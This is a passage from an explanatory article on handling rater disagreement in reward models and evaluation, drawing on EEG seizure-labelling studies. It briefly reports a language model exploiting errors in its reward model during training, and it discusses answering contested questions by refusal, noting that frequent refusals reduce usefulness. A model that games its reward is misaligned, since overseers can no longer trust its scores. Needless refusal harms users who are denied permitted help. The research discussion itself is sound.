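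Real reward models also separate disputed answers more than they should. *Diverging Preferences* tested a model trained on the combined scores from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. The average gap between the model's rewards for two answers was 1.57 when raters agreed on a winner and only somewhat smaller, 1.22, when they disagreed. When most raters called the pair a tie, the gap was 0.86.

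A small gap is also a poor sign that raters disagree. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair as more doubtful than a randomly chosen undisputed one. Models that give each answer a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49, where guessing gives 0.5, even when trained on every rater's vote instead of the majority's.

### Predicting a spread as well as a mean

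Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In the simplest version, the distribution is normal, with a mean μ and a standard deviation *s*. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(*s*_A² + *s*_B²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. In the example above, the blunt answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. The formula gives 63/37 splits for its two comparisons, closer to the truth than 68/32, and near certainty for the good answer over the dull one.

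We can estimate the blunt answer's spread only when raters compare it with several other answers. We can't infer the spreads from an even split on a single pair, because answers with equal means split raters 50-50 whatever *s* is.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's early comparisons, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained reward models on both kinds without labeling which was which. They then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often each model ranked the harmful answer higher. The cautious versions ranked each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores instead of the mean.

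| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten or so score levels, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten or so score levels, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use a version that predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores instead of a normal distribution. Predicting a spread did not help by itself. When answers were ranked by the mean, both versions preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did. Ranking by the low percentile produced the improvement. An answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 has a 1st percentile of −2.7, while an answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a 1st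 percentile of −0.2, so the second ranks higher under the cautious rule. The same rule would also count against an answer that most raters love and a few hate, even if it could not harm anybody.

*Diverging Preferences* improved the training by taking into account how strongly raters preferred an answer. A score difference under 0.5 counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. On MultiPref, this raised AUROC for finding disputed pairs to 0.62 without lowering accuracy. A related model that predicts the share of raters who would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Both do better than guessing, but a developer relying on them would still miss many disputes.

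Pairwise choices also don't determine the size of the spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 10 doesn't change any predicted preference. The paper fixes the scale with two thresholds, or anchors, which could correspond to "acceptable" and "excellent". The share of raters who place an answer above a threshold τ is Φ((μ − τ) / *s*), so two thresholds give two equations for μ and *s*.

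Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84 percent of raters place an answer above the lower threshold and 16 percent place it above the higher one, the answer's mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 60 and 40 percent, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4. A developer could collect these labels by asking raters about each answer separately.

Fang and colleagues set the thresholds using scores that an existing reward model or a DeepSeek language model gave each answer, instead of asking people. They then trained reward models on four collections with several votes per pair. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks for 3-billion-parameter models trained on two of the collections.

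| Training method | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and spread, soft labels | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread, with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

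Soft labels beat majority labels in three of the four columns but did clearly worse in the first. Adding a spread without anchors slightly reduced accuracy in three columns. Anchors helped, but they also gave the model a stronger system's judgement of each answer, which the other methods did not receive. Some of the gain may therefore come from copying that judgement rather than from a better estimate of the spread. A Bradley–Terry model trained with the same extra labels would help separate the two effects.

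Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a small language model and had a larger reward model grade its answers. With majority labels, or with a spread but no anchors, the grades soon fell as the language model learned to exploit errors in its reward model. They report no rapid fall for the Bradley–Terry model with soft labels, and the anchored models stayed strong throughout. This is a more practical argument for soft labels than the mixed accuracy figures, though the grades came from a model rather than from people.

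A normal distribution has only one peak, so it can't accurately represent raters who split into two camps. For the blunt answer, it would peak near 1, although no rater gave a score close to that. Wang and colleagues address this with a diffusion reward model, which turns random noise into a possible score for an answer. Repeating this many times produces a distribution that can have several peaks, and they report more peaks for answers that people disagree about.

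But the peaks may not always indicate camps of raters. When the training data contain only comparisons, Wang and colleagues give the preferred answer a made-up score one point above the other's. If raters who have no preference must choose, similar answers will sometimes get the higher score and sometimes the lower one. The model could then learn two peaks even though the raters had no preference.

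### How further training amplifies the majority

Even a perfect reward model doesn't ensure that the finished language model will reflect the raters' split. The next stage of training rewards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The language model is trained to maximise

average score − β × KL divergence from the original model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by *e* to the power of its score divided by β, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers, the odds of A over B become

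original odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. With β at 0.1, the formula raises the raters' odds to the 10th power. A 60/40 preference has odds of 1.5, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58, so the model gives answer A about 98 percent of the time. The table assumes both answers were equally likely at first.

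| Raters who prefer A | Score gap | Share of A with β = 1 | Share of A with β = 0.1 | Share of A with β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 99.9999% | Almost 100% |

Even if the original model gave answer A only 10 percent of the time, a 60/40 preference for A with β at 0.1 would raise that to 87 percent. The same result holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

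These figures describe the end point of ideal training. Developers usually stop earlier, and some rescale the scores, which has the same effect as changing β. But the direction of the effect is clear, and it applies to style as well as opinions. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for short stories about a doctor, it kept reusing the same name and family relationship.

EEG classifiers don't need this second stage. If a classifier gives a segment a 60 percent chance of being a seizure and a 30 percent chance of being LPD, the software can show those numbers to a clinician, who can then look at more of the recording. This information is lost only if the software reports just the most likely class. In AI feedback, the predicted preference is an intermediate step, and the user sees one answer with no sign that 40 percent of raters would have chosen another. The EEG evidence therefore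 supports the claim that soft labels improve reward models more directly than the claim that they lead to better-balanced answers.

### Preserving a split in the trained model

Slocum and colleagues trace the amplification to the KL penalty, which keeps answers both varied and close to what the original model would write. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, still uses β to control closeness to the original model but adds a separate parameter, α, to control variety. If two answers were equally likely at first, their final odds are (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/α).

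If α equals β, Soft Preference Learning is the same as ordinary training. With α at 1, a 60/40 preference stays 60/40, and with α at 0.2 it becomes 88/12. Developers can already make a model's answers more varied by raising its temperature, which flattens the probabilities of each next word. But high temperatures soon produce nonsense, because one unlikely word can make the rest of the answer incoherent. Soft Preference Learning flattens the probabilities of whole answers instead.

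In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the method balanced variety and quality better than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations of measures. It also helped with difficult maths problems when the model could try many times. On the hardest questions in one collection, it solved as many in 84 attempts as ordinary DPO did in 128. Ordinary DPO did better on easy and medium questions, where variety mostly means more wrong answers.

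Quality still fell at high values of α, and the method worked best well short of giving each view a share of answers proportional to its support among raters. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noisy votes may be one reason. They trained on Anthropic's early comparisons, where much of the raters' disagreement may be random. If so, amplifying the majority removes errors, much as taking a majority vote does. A developer should find out why raters disagree before choosing α. The main experiments measured how varied the answers were, so they don't show whether each view appeared as often as raters held it.

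*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) preserves disagreement between raters by training several reward models. Each model has a weight and prefers one output in every pair. The total weight of the models that prefer A should match the share of raters who do, so for a 60/40 pair it would be 0.6. The developer trains a separate language model on each reward model and, for each request, picks one with probability equal to its weight. Amplification then does little harm, because the language models that always give A are used only 60 percent of the time.

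The reward models are trained in sequence. The first learns the vote shares, and each later one learns the errors that remain. On four collections, two to four models were enough to match the vote shares better than any single model that always sides with the majority. This is an easy comparison to win, because such a model counts as predicting 100 percent on a 60/40 pair, whereas a single Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 0.41 predicts 60 percent. The advantage of several models comes after further training, a stage that Halpern and colleagues only approximated by having each reward model choose among 100 ready-made answers.

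The models also may not correspond to real groups of people. Many mixtures of opinions produce the same vote shares, so nobody can identify the true one without knowing who cast each vote. A developer shouldn't label one of the models "cautious users", for example, without checking it against those users' votes.

### Acting on a known split

Halpern and colleagues recommend reproducing the raters' split at random for creative work such as stories, where variety is welcome. It would be a bad way to answer the earlier question about a safe dose of painkiller, because luck would decide whether the user got the figures or a refusal. A developer who knows that raters disagree about an answer has four other options.

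The developer can make the system answer cautiously, either by ranking answers by a low percentile of their predicted scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did, or by training the system to stay neutral or decline. Halpern and colleagues consider neutrality or refusal often safer on highly contested subjects, but warn that frequent refusals make a system less useful and that a neutral tone can hide a biased framing. Caution also isn't always a compromise, since declining is one of the two answers that raters disagree about in the painkiller example.

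**The system can offer both views**, either as separate answers or combined into one. This suits questions of value, where a user may want to know that people disagree, but not factual disputes, where it could put a wrong drug dose next to the right one. It also makes answers longer, and length can itself divide raters. *Diverging Preferences* found that length played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref disagreements it examined and 44 percent of those from HelpSteer2.

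**Asking the user** works well when raters split because the request is unclear or the choice is a matter of taste, such as how much detail to give. The system can also store the answer and use it to choose among models trained on different preferences. But training on automatic grades could teach the system to stop asking, even if users would prefer to be asked. In *Diverging Preferences*, a language model graded replies to unclear prompts. It gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to replies that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked for clarification.

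**Sending the item to experts** makes sense when the raters lacked knowledge that an expert has. A pharmacist can check a dose, much as a specialist can settle some doubtful EEG segments by looking at a longer recording. Users expect a reply within seconds, so expert review is more practical for training data and common questions than for live conversations. Experts may disagree too, as the HealthBench physicians did on more than a fifth of cases. If they still disagree after seeing all the relevant information, the system should present the question to the user as open.

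## Testing a model against raters who disagree

Developers usually test a classifier or a reward model by comparing its answers with people's. If those people disagree, the result depends on whom the developers asked and how they combined the answers. EEG researchers have tried several ways of handling this. Most of their methods use only the raters' votes, not the recordings, so AI developers can apply them too.

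### Leaving each expert out

An expert has an unfair advantage over a model if the consensus includes the expert's own vote. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins. Each matches the majority 75 percent of the time, because each vote helps to decide it. A fourth person who tosses a coin but has no vote matches it only 50 percent of the time, and a model is in that person's position.

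*Development of Expert-level Classification of Seizures and Other Highly Epileptiform Brain Activity* removed this advantage by scoring each of SPaRCNet's 20 experts against the consensus of the other 19. Leaving out one expert changed 4.67 percent of the consensus labels. The figure was 9.52 percent for LRDA and 7.62 percent for seizure, but only 1.91 percent for GPD and zero for "other". A single vote can therefore decide the label of a segment when the vote is close, even with ten or more voters.

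SPaRCNet's developers counted it as outperforming an expert if, at some probability cutoff, it had the same false positive rate as the expert and a higher sensitivity. This test favors the model because the cutoff can be different for each expert, whereas a hospital would have to choose one cutoff and keep it.

It may seem impossible for a model to beat the experts who define the correct answer. The makers give an invented example with three raters, two classes (here A and B) and a model that has learned to reproduce the majority:

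| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | A | A | B | A | A |
| Case 2 | A | B | A | A | A |
| Case 3 | A | A | B | A | A |
| Case 4 | B | B | A | B | B |
| Case 5 | A | B | B | B | B |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 40% | | 100% |

The example only shows that such a result is possible. Every case has a two-to-one vote, so if each rater were scored only against the other two, no rater would ever match an answer those two agreed on. Real models instead beat individual experts because they learn from many people's votes, and one expert's lapses and habits have little influence on them.

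For the same reason, agreement between raters does not limit a model's accuracy. Some researchers had expected programs that classify EEGs as normal or abnormal to stop improving at about 90 percent accuracy, because human readers agree with each other only 82 to 88 percent of the time. Zhu, Canham and Western (2023), in *Scope and Arbitration in Machine Learning Clinical EEG Classification*, reached an average of 93.3 percent. They explain that a model can learn to replicate the judgement of the one team that labelled the data. A different team might agree with the model less often, so a developer should also test it against labels from raters outside that team.

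### Scoring against one rater at a time

Most tests combine the raters' votes into a majority label before scoring the model. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that this is often a mistake. They recommend scoring the model against each rater separately and averaging the scores when the question has no factual answer, or when a mistake on an obvious item does more harm than one on a borderline item.

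The two methods can rank models in opposite order. Suppose raters split 95 to 5 on 45 comments and 55 to 45 on another 55. Model A gives the majority answer on the first group and the minority answer on the second, while model B does the reverse. A randomly chosen rater would agree with A 67.5 percent of the time and with B 32.5 percent of the time. But B would match the majority label of a large panel on 55 percent of the comments and A on only 45 percent, because the majority label treats a 55 to 45 split the same as a 95 to 5 split.

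If the question has a factual answer and all mistakes are equally harmful, Resnick and colleagues recommend testing the model against the facts. Raters' votes are not a reliable substitute. Suppose the raters' labels are wrong on 10 percent of items. A perfect model would match 90 percent of the labels. A model that repeated all the raters' mistakes and made an equal number of its own would also match 90 percent, but it would be right only 80 percent of the time.

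### How many raters a model is worth

A score such as 80 percent agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do. Resnick and colleagues therefore convert it into a number of people, which they call rater equivalence. The calculation has four steps:

1. Set aside one rater's vote on each item as the answer to predict.
2. Combine the votes of *k* other raters into a probability for each answer, and score that prediction, for example by cross-entropy.
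3. Score the model's prediction against the same set-aside vote.
4. Repeat with different raters and larger values of *k* until the panel does as well as the model.

A model's rater equivalence is between 1 and 2 if it predicts the next vote slightly better than one rater does and slightly worse than two raters do. The table gives results from three earlier projects that Resnick and colleagues reanalysed.

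| What made the prediction | Rater equivalence |
|---|---|
| A classifier of personal attacks in Wikipedia comments | 4.24 |
| The same classifier, with its probabilities adjusted to match how often raters said yes | 7.63 |
| Reddit's vote totals, used to predict which of two images people prefer | 2.39 |
| A classifier of how credible news events are | 0.48 |

The credibility classifier was less informative than one person's ratings of half the events. The 7.63 figure is imprecise because adding a rater to a panel of that size barely improves its prediction. The comment classifier's developers had reported that it beat groups of three people but lost to groups of five, using a different sample of comments and the majority rating of ten people as the reference.

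The result also depends on how the panel's votes are combined. With a single vote, the vote share is always 0 or 1, and cross-entropy heavily penalises that certainty when the next rater disagrees. Resnick and colleagues instead base the panel's prediction on how raters voted on other items. If two yes votes and one no were followed by another yes 90 percent of the time, the prediction is 0.9. When they used plain vote shares, Reddit's equivalence rose from 2.39 to 11.41, so a developer can make a model look several times better by combining the human votes badly.

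If each item has three votes, one has to serve as the answer, so a developer can test a panel of at most two raters. A high figure also shows only that the model predicts raters well. If nearly all the raters make the same error, as the specialists did on some epilepsy cases, a model that also makes it will score highly.

### Whether a model can stand in for a rater

Several companies and research groups have claimed that their seizure detectors match human experts, but they used different tests. In *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025) compared nine ways to test this claim for seizure detection in newborns. They simulated groups of 30 raters, some accurate and some not, and checked whether each test passed the accurate raters and rejected the others.

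The best test replaces each expert in turn with the model and measures the average change in kappa for the whole group. The model passes if kappa falls by no more than a margin based on the uncertainty in the experts' own kappa. This test scored 0.96 to 0.99 on a weighted measure of accuracy. A more lenient test, which the model passes if it can replace at least one expert, scored 0.66, the same as passing every rater. A stricter test, which the model passes only if it can replace every expert, rejected many accurate raters.

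Kljajic and colleagues also tried the best test with Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa. The test worked equally well when seizures were common, but its score fell to between 0.80 and 0.85 when seizures made up about 4 percent of the data. When one class is more than about ten times as common as the other, AC1 can stay above 0.9 even if a rater misses every example of the rare class. AI developers should be careful with AC1 for the same reason when they measure agreement on rare harms.

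Whether a real detector passes can also depend on the choice of test. Kljajic and colleagues examined a detector from 2019 using recordings of 79 babies, each annotated by three experts. An earlier validation study had found the detector no worse than the experts by another criterion. In the new test, the lower bound on the change in kappa was −0.176, below the permitted −0.077, so the detector failed. It passed a different test, which compares the experts' agreement with one another to the detector's agreement with their majority.

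The simulated raters were simpler than real ones. Two of the paper's four authors work for a company, CergenX, and one of them had used the recommended test to support a claim that his own detector performs at expert level. The margin also grows when the experts' kappa is uncertain, so on a small test set a model can fall further below the experts and still pass.

AI researchers have developed similar tests for language models that judge text or images. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, leave out one rater at a time and check whether the model's answers fit the remaining raters' answers at least as well as the left-out rater's do, with a small allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the raters. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

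Many collections of AI feedback have different raters for each item, so this test can't be used on them. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) instead draw three human votes on each item, replace one with the model's answer and measure how disagreement changes. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10 percent, after allowing for chance. They tested 18 models on 20 collections. The models passed in 35 percent of the pairings of model and collection with a standard prompt, and in 47 percent with each model's best prompt. The second figure is inflated because trying several prompts gives a model several chances to pass.

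One collection of photographs had known correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people on these photographs, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

A pass often means less for preferences. In most of the collections that compared AI outputs, human agreement was below 0.2 on a chance-corrected scale. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is 0.2 or above. A model can also pass by following the largest group of raters and ignoring a smaller one.

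Passing the test doesn't show that a model preserves disagreement. In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, the model's answers raised agreement. That helps if the developer wants one answer per item, but it can hide real disagreement. Omar and colleagues offer a version of the test that is run separately on each group of raters, and another that also fails models that raise agreement too much.

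### How the choice of reviewers changes the result

*Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* tested one algorithm against many versions of the human labels. Five reviewers read all 604 EEGs, two more read 382 of them, and the reviewers agreed on the overall label about 70 percent of the time. They also judged whether each recording showed electrographic status epilepticus, meaning a seizure lasting at least ten minutes or seizures filling at least 20 percent of an hour. The condition needs urgent treatment but was rare in these recordings.

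In the table, specificity is the share of condition-free recordings that the algorithm or reviewer left unflagged. Where the study used several panels, the percentages are medians.

| Reference | Cases | Algorithm: sensitivity, specificity | Reviewers: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all reviewers | 8 | 87.5%, 93.9% | 75%, 99.0% |
| Majority without the reviewer being tested | 3 to 8 | 100%, 93.5% | 60%, 98.7% |
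| Majority of three reviewers, tested on the others | 4 to 18 | 71.4%, 93.9% | 50%, 98.4% |
| Only recordings with at least 80% agreement | 2 | 100%, 95.2% | – |

The algorithm's output was the same every time, but its typical sensitivity ranged from 71 to 100 percent. *Impact of Inter-rater Variability When Determining Presence of Electrographic Status Epilepticus* (Dorriz, Johung and colleagues, 2024) had found an even wider range in an earlier analysis of 222 EEGs. Depending on which three of five reviewers set the answer, there were one to eight cases, and the algorithm's sensitivity ranged from 50 to 100 percent.

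With so few cases, even a fixed panel gives an imprecise result. Finding seven of eight cases is compatible with a true sensitivity between 47 and almost 100 percent.

Leaving out a reviewer also raised the threshold for a majority from three votes out of five (60 percent) to three out of four (75 percent). When the study left out the reviewer who diagnosed the condition most readily, the number of cases fell from eight to three. A panel with an even number of reviewers would avoid this problem, because an odd number would remain after one was left out.

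The algorithm found more cases than the typical reviewer but also raised more false alarms, about 39 in 600 recordings compared with 8, so part of its higher sensitivity comes from a lower threshold. It still did better than the most lenient reviewer, who found every case but had more than twice the algorithm's rate of false alarms. Both studies have authors who work for Ceribell, which makes the algorithm and funded the earlier study.

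Testing only on recordings that reviewers agreed about would have left out most of the cases of status epilepticus. At least 80 percent of reviewers agreed about status epilepticus on 582 of the 604 EEGs, but these included only two of the eight cases. Keeping only unanimous labels would have a similar effect in the recordings of newborns. The vote counts that Kljajic and colleagues give for the 79 babies show that dropping every disputed sample would remove only about 9 percent of the data, but nearly half of the samples that at least one expert had marked as a seizure.

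### The best score a perfect model can expect

As in the Kaggle contest, chance keeps even a perfect model's KL divergence from the vote shares above zero. To see by how much, let *p* be the split in the whole population of raters, *p̂* the shares among the *n* who voted and *q* the model's prediction. On average,

KL(*p̂*, *q*) = KL(*p*, *q*) + KL(*p̂*, *p*)

The first term on the right is the model's real error. The second is the floor, which comes entirely from chance in the votes. With many votes, it is about

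(*K* − 1) / 2*n*

where *K* is the number of live classes, those that raters have a real chance of choosing. For three live classes and ten votes, the floor is 2/20, or 0.10. The formula follows from a standard result that *Finite-sample concentration of the empirical relative entropy around its mean* (2022) describes. As *n* grows, 2*n* times the second term approaches a chi-squared distribution with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of *K* − 1.

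The approximation is less accurate for small panels. *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy* (2019) proves a bound for any number of votes, which implies that the floor is at most twice the formula's value. The table compares the formula with exact values for two classes, using natural logarithms.

| True split | Floor with 3 votes | Floor with 10 votes |
|---|---|---|
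| Formula for two live classes | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 50/50 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 70/30 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 90/10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 99/1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

If a typical test segment in the Kaggle contest had ten votes and two or three classes that experts might plausibly choose, chance contributed 0.05 to 0.10 of the winning score of 0.272, and the winner's real error was about 0.17 to 0.22. Most segments probably don't divide experts among all six classes. If they did, chance would contribute 0.25, and the winner's real error would be only about 0.02.

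The floor is the same for every entry scored on the same votes, so it doesn't affect their ranking. But scores can't be compared between test sets with different numbers of votes per pair. A perfect model would score about 0.05 on evenly split pairs with ten votes each and 0.22 on the same pairs with three.

With three votes per pair, which is common in preference data, the floor can hide most of the difference between a good model and a useless one. On pairs that split raters 70/30, a perfect model would score 0.21 on average and a model that always predicts 50/50 would score 0.29, so a developer who expects a good model to score near zero would reject both.

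A developer can estimate the floor by simulation. For each item, a program uses the model's probabilities to draw as many votes as the real item has, then calculates the KL divergence between those simulated votes and the model's prediction. If the real score is clearly higher than the simulated average, the model's probabilities are wrong. This works only if the real votes are a random sample. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, left out the votes that agreed least, so a model that predicted the raters' true split would score worse than it would on all the votes.

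### A test plan for AI feedback

The plan below applies these methods to AI feedback. The arithmetic is the same as in EEG scoring, but nobody appears to have tried the whole plan on a reward model.

One vote per item can be enough for training, but a test set needs many more. A developer could collect 20 votes on each of 300 randomly chosen items, or 6,000 in total. The floor for comparisons of two answers would then be about 0.025, and the developer could measure a rater equivalence of up to 19. The set should include disputed items in their natural proportion. The developer should keep every valid vote and use none of them for training.

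The developer should report results separately for clear, moderately disputed and evenly split items, but should not use the same votes to sort the items and score the model. Suppose every item truly splits raters 80/20 and the model correctly predicts 0.8 each time. With ten votes per item, 11 percent of the items will look unanimous, and the model will seem too cautious on them. On another 12 percent, the popular answer will get six votes or fewer, and the model will seem too confident. Using ten of the 20 raters to sort the items and the other ten to score the model avoids both errors.

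Sorting by the model's own prediction is also safe. The developer can collect the pairs for which the model gives answer A a probability of about 70 percent and check whether about 70 percent of the votes went to A. For a reward model, the developer first converts the gap between its scores for the two answers into a probability.

The test raters' votes should not have been used to train the model, and the raters should resemble the people who will use the system. If groups of users may disagree, each group needs enough votes for a separate score. Resnick and colleagues suggest calculating rater equivalence for each group, which would show whether the model predicts one group well and another badly.

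Some test items should have answers the developer can check, such as a date, a calculation or whether a program runs. The developer can then score the model, the individual raters and their majority vote against those answers. If the model is wrong mainly where the majority is wrong, it has probably learned the raters' mistakes, and more votes from similar raters won't correct them.

### Signs of failure

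A good average score can hide specific faults, so a developer should look for them directly.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The model gives 95 percent to one answer on items that split new raters 60/40 | Training on majority labels, or overfitting |
| It is about equally unsure of every item | It has learned to be cautious in general, not which items divide people |
| It does much better on the training raters than on new ones | It has learned those raters' habits |
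| It predicts one group of users much worse than the others | Too few votes from that group, or a single target for groups that disagree |
| It agrees with raters but fails on checkable facts | The raters share a mistake |
| The better of two models changes when different raters set the answer | The panel is too small, or the groups of raters really differ |
| Its uncertainty follows the length of the answers | It is using length as a substitute for disagreement |

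The last sign needs checking because length can be a real cause of disagreement, as it was in MultiPref. The developer can compare pairs of answers with similar lengths. If the model is still less certain about the pairs that divide raters, it has learned something besides length. The developer can also add a few harmless sentences to one answer and show both versions to new raters. If their votes stay the same but the model becomes much less certain, its uncertainty depends on length.
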